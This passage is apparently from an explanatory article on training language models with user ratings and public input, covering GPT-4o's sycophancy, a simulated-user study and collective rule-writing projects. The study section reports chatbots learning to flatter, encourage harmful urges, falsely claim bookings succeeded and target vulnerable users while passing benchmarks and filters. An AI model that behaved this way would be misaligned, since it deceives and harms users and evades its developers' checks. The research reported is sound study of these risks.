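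As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on thumbs. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although the scores on each signal are the same.

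OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were good, but user ratings had also helped to train the model, so a test based partly on similar ratings was unlikely to expose a fault that users rated highly. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

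OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits the evidence from simulated shopping, where people were equally satisfied with honest and misleading advice until they saw what they had bought. Users may enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it, or be harmed by it, over weeks.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and had since left OpenAI. He thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still regards the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It responded to the sycophancy problem by adding tests for it and promising to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

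The company called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish results for a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of user ratings more directly, although with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model predicted how those users would rate its answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, using a version of KTO, the method that learns from single good-or-bad labels.

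| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes an urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails without the user seeing | Not hearing about an error | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
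| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar results with Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Every simulated user in this first experiment rewarded the bad behaviour, so the experiment mainly shows that training can overcome a model's earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for the conversations about urges, since many people would value honest advice, so they ran another version in which as few as 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

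Training on user approval can favour treating vulnerable users differently even if they are a small minority. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of good advice, while vulnerable users approve of it 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice earns 79.0% approval. Giving only the vulnerable users encouragement instead raises this to 80.2%. Training would therefore favour encouraging them, but a company that looked only at average approval would see a small improvement.

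This strategy works only if the chatbot can recognise vulnerable users. The simulation made that fairly easy by describing users' character, for example as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the chatbot also targeted vulnerable users when they weren't explicitly described as gullible. Real conversations may offer weaker clues, though a chatbot that remembers past chats could have many more.

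Paid labelling usually carries less risk of this kind because a model has little information about the labeller who will judge its answer. Training can make it better at pleasing labellers in general, but it can't easily adapt to one person's weaknesses. Anthropic's early labellers were an exception, because they judged replies in their own conversations.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons or data from PKU-SafeRLHF. The added data made up as much as 75% of the training data in some tests, but it had little effect. One possible reason is that KTO needs separate good and bad examples, so the researchers treated the preferred reply in each comparison as good, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred replies in Anthropic's harm data were themselves harmful.

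Another approach was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the problem, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about a successful booking, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to classify this as manipulation.

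The study involved no real people. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to collect ratings would be expensive and could be unethical. The study shows what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how often real users give such ratings. The GPT-4o episode involved real users, but OpenAI had changed several things at once.

Standard tests might not reveal the problem. Training on exploitable ratings often left scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the harmful behaviour remained. A developer would be more likely to find the problem by checking the chatbot's answers in the kinds of conversation used in training. Outsiders rarely have access to those conversations, and even when GPT-4o-mini checked them,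 it often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice tasks.

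## What does the public contribute when it can write and discuss?

Feedback buttons let users complain about an answer they have already received, using categories the company chose. Since 2023, a few projects have asked members of the public broader questions about what rules a model should follow, what people value in a difficult situation, or why they prefer one answer to another. A model can't learn from such replies directly, so someone has to turn them into rules or labels, and much of what people said can be lost in the process.

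### Proposing rules and voting on them

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, replaced the written principles in Constitutional AI with principles from the public. About 1,000 American adults took part. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as representative by age, gender, income and geography.

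Participants used Polis, a website that shows people short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. They could also add statements for others to vote on, but they couldn't reply to each other. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers then removed repetition and reworded the successful statements as instructions, each beginning "Choose the response that", for a model that judges answers.

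Polis also sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. To select statements that both groups supported, the researchers multiplied the shares of each group that agreed. If 60% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If 95% of one group and 25% of the other agree, it scores about 0.24, even though 60% of people agree overall in both cases when the groups are the same size. This scoring stops one group from imposing its rules on the other. But votes, like comparisons, don't record how strongly people feel, so a rule that one group badly needs can lose to one that everybody mildly likes.

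About half the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. One principle favoured responses that are accessible to people with disabilities. Labellers who choose between two answers can express this preference only if the answers differ in accessibility.

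The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, on a test of stereotypes. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. (Constitutional AI had already made Anthropic's assistant less evasive, so this was a further change.)

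Because the training method was the same for both models, this is good evidence that what the public writes can change how a model behaves. It doesn't show which principles reduced the bias, or whether the participants would have thought the resulting model reflected their wishes. The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller. The company's model card for Claude 3, published in 2024, mentions one added principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

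### Discussions and interviews

People who only vote on statements don't hear why others disagree. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants discussed examples of language model output and what they would want a model to do instead. The researchers used the discussions to draft rules.

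A discussion can reveal concerns that people would not have thought to put in a comment box. It could also expose patterns that individual chatbot users wouldn't notice, such as the unequal salary advice. Discussions are hard to scale because somebody has to recruit each group, lead the conversation and interpret the transcript. STELA produced norms and draft rules but didn't train a model, so it can't show whether the discussions would have changed a model's behaviour.

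Moral graph elicitation uses a chatbot to interview people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), with funding from OpenAI.

The researchers recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and gave them three deliberately divisive prompts, one of which asked for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked each person how a model should respond, then what they would pay attention to in such a situation, and summarised the reply as a value. Someone who began with "tell her not to do it" might end up with a value about helping her find people she trusts. Participants then read short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each "yes" adds weight to an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows form the moral graph, and a developer would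 train a model on the values that participants tended to judge wiser.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone naming those people as experts. Counting votes for and against an answer could not have produced that result, because such votes don't record which considerations people accept once they hear them.

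A value that a chatbot draws out over several questions may be a constructed preference, which the person forms during the interview, partly from the chatbot's wording. People may also approve of a summary of themselves because it is flattering. The researchers left model training for later work, so the approval figures cover the process and the graph, not a model's answers.

### Rankings with reasons

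OpenAI's project stayed closer to ordinary labelling. In February 2025, the company mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of similar size, intended to compare people's views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

Just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. Three of the answers were meant to reflect different realistic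 opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

The researchers asked a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

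If the 80% counts pairs of answers, random ranking would score 50%, so the result is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the document. A ranker that already favours popular answers would agree with many participants whatever the Spec contained. Reversing some of the Spec's rules would help to separate its effect from that of the earlier training, much as Findeis and colleagues reversed labels to test their extracted rules.

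### From a reason to a rule

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the survey into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, using both the rankings and the written reasons, and drafted changes. The ranker then applied each draft, and the researchers kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address each change.

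In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. A ranking might show that people preferred a gentle answer to a factual one, but it can't show whether they preferred it for its tone or because they thought the user was in danger.

The automated method is also limited because it uses participants' written reasons to suggest rules but selects the rules using rankings of only the answers shown. Suppose several participants wrote that a chatbot should ask whether a friend or relative could stay with the user. If none of the four answers did so, a rule requiring it might not change their order, in which case it would gain nothing in the test, however many people had asked for it.

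Reading everything by hand avoids this problem, but it depends on one reader's judgement and becomes impractical as the number of participants grows. Neither method included checking with participants whether the proposed wording expressed what they had meant, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of the project. A short follow-up survey could have done this, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct a program's guesses about their reasons.

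### Which proposals OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, changes already under way and practical constraints. They distinguished proposals that clarified existing principles from those that changed them. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

The clearest adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps the ban on manipulation but allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician, party or campaign. A request for a speech against a named senator might have seemed too specific to count as "general", but it clearly fits the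 new wording.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same change and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content. OpenAI declined because someone could use such content to target individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change to do more research and product work first.

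Two months later, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred models from writing erotica outside contexts such as science, history or art. According to a note in it, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, so the survey confirmed a demand that OpenAI already knew about.

Two other passages in that version match what participants wanted. One gives an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" as unscientific and harmful, and treats a refusal to do so as a violation. The other tells the model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk of suicide, even if the user hasn't mentioned it. The survey may have prompted both, but the review also covered changes that OpenAI was already making for other reasons.

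Changing the Spec does not by itself change how OpenAI's models behave. The models did not fully follow the document in October 2025, as the company states in its introduction. The August publication measures how well people agreed with the ranker, but it does not compare a released model's answers before and after the changes. Anthropic's project provides better evidence about behaviour, although it involved research models.

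### After the 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI kept the idea of public input and said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was investing in methods like collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The update removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

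In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. One red line rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", so the principle behind OpenAI's refusal to allow more tailored political content has survived.

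It is less certain that the public's own changes survived the reorganisation. There was no obvious reason to remove the clarification for broad audiences, since a rule about political persuasion isn't style guidance. But the reorganisation involved many small edits, so a single sentence, or an example about conversion therapy, may have been removed or weakened even if the overall structure was kept.

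The removals also show that such passages have little protection. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that it treated them as matters of style. People outside the company can criticise such a decision, but the 2025 survey gave them no power to block it.

The new emphasis on context may also make public input matter less. The survey covered default behaviour, meaning what a model should do when it has little information about the user. A model that relies more on saved memories and past conversations with a user will use shared defaults less often.

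### Does asking about answers leave power untouched?

Suresh and colleagues judge such projects by how much power they give participants. They use an existing scale with four levels: consultation (collecting people's preferences), inclusion, collaboration, and ownership (the people affected shape the whole design). They place ordinary RLHF at consultation and most projects that write rules, including Anthropic's, at inclusion, with one important reservation about what is at stake.

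| Question | Ordinary RLHF | Rules written with public input |
|---|---|---|
| What is participation for? | Improving quality by the developer's standards | Making the model reflect people's values |
| Who takes part? | Workers who can supply a set number of judgements | People the project team selects, often as a representative sample |
| What form does it take? | Usually ranking pairs of answers | Votes, written comments, online discussions or interviews, for a limited time |
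| What can it change? | The behaviour of a model that already exists | The same, with no guarantee of how each contribution affects it |

Some researchers argue that any model meant for almost every use has a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much the public can shape it. Participation works best when a specific group knows what a system is for and how it could hurt them. Nobody can list all the people a general-purpose model will affect or the ways they will use it. A vote on the model's principles also doesn't decide whether a company should build it, what data it should learn from or where customers should use it.

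Cooper and Zafiroglu think discussion would improve on ChatGPT's feedback buttons, but they expect that deliberating about rules for a model's answers would do little to change the balance of power between companies, users and the public. The discussions they recommend would also cover what language models are for, and would need support from lasting institutions.

For example, a school might consider using a chatbot to counsel pupils. Parents could help write excellent rules about privacy, tone and when to alert an adult, but they could not use those rules to say that the school should hire a counsellor instead.

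The main argument for the larger projects is practical. A thousand people can vote on statements or rank answers in a few weeks. Because they all use the same format, researchers can compare their replies across countries or with an existing set of rules. Anthropic was also able to measure how the public's principles affected a model. A broad conversation about purposes may matter more, but it is harder to tell whether a company has acted on it. The larger projects also involve far more people than the small group who did most of the labelling for Anthropic's first helpful assistant.

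Seeking feedback from a variety of people may be worthwhile even if the only aim is a better model. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that people in different social positions notice different errors and hidden assumptions. They don't think each person needs to give balanced feedback, because combining several clear and conflicting views can produce a balanced result. Their argument supports a wider choice of participants, but it is hard to reconcile with methods that keep only what everyone accepts. The Polis score removes many of the conflicting views before the model can learn from them, and OpenAI also focused on preferences that its participants shared.

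OpenAI's decision about tailored political content gives both sides some support. Participants asked for such content and the company refused, which fits the critics' view of who holds power. The Spec's order of authority places OpenAI above developers and users, and does not include the public as a group. But the refusal may well have been right. Participants had judged single answers in isolation, while the danger of political targeting comes from millions of messages, most of them sent to people who never asked for one. OpenAI noted that participants had not been asked to weigh such effects.

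A group that discussed the risk first might have reached the same decision as the company, or found a narrower rule that allowed harmless uses. None of the four projects tested this. Anthropic's project trained a model on the public's rules without any discussion among participants, and STELA held discussions but did not train a model.

Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation closer to where people use a model. They would add a shared layer between the general model and each product, for a field such as health care, finance or journalism. In reproductive health, for example, patients and clinicians could agree on standards and build common tools, which several clinics could then adapt for their own chatbots. The people affected would be easier to identify, and they could discuss whether a particular use was a good idea. But such a product would still inherit faults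 from the general model. Suresh and colleagues accept that it isn't yet clear how a community would check that an adapted model was fit for its purpose.
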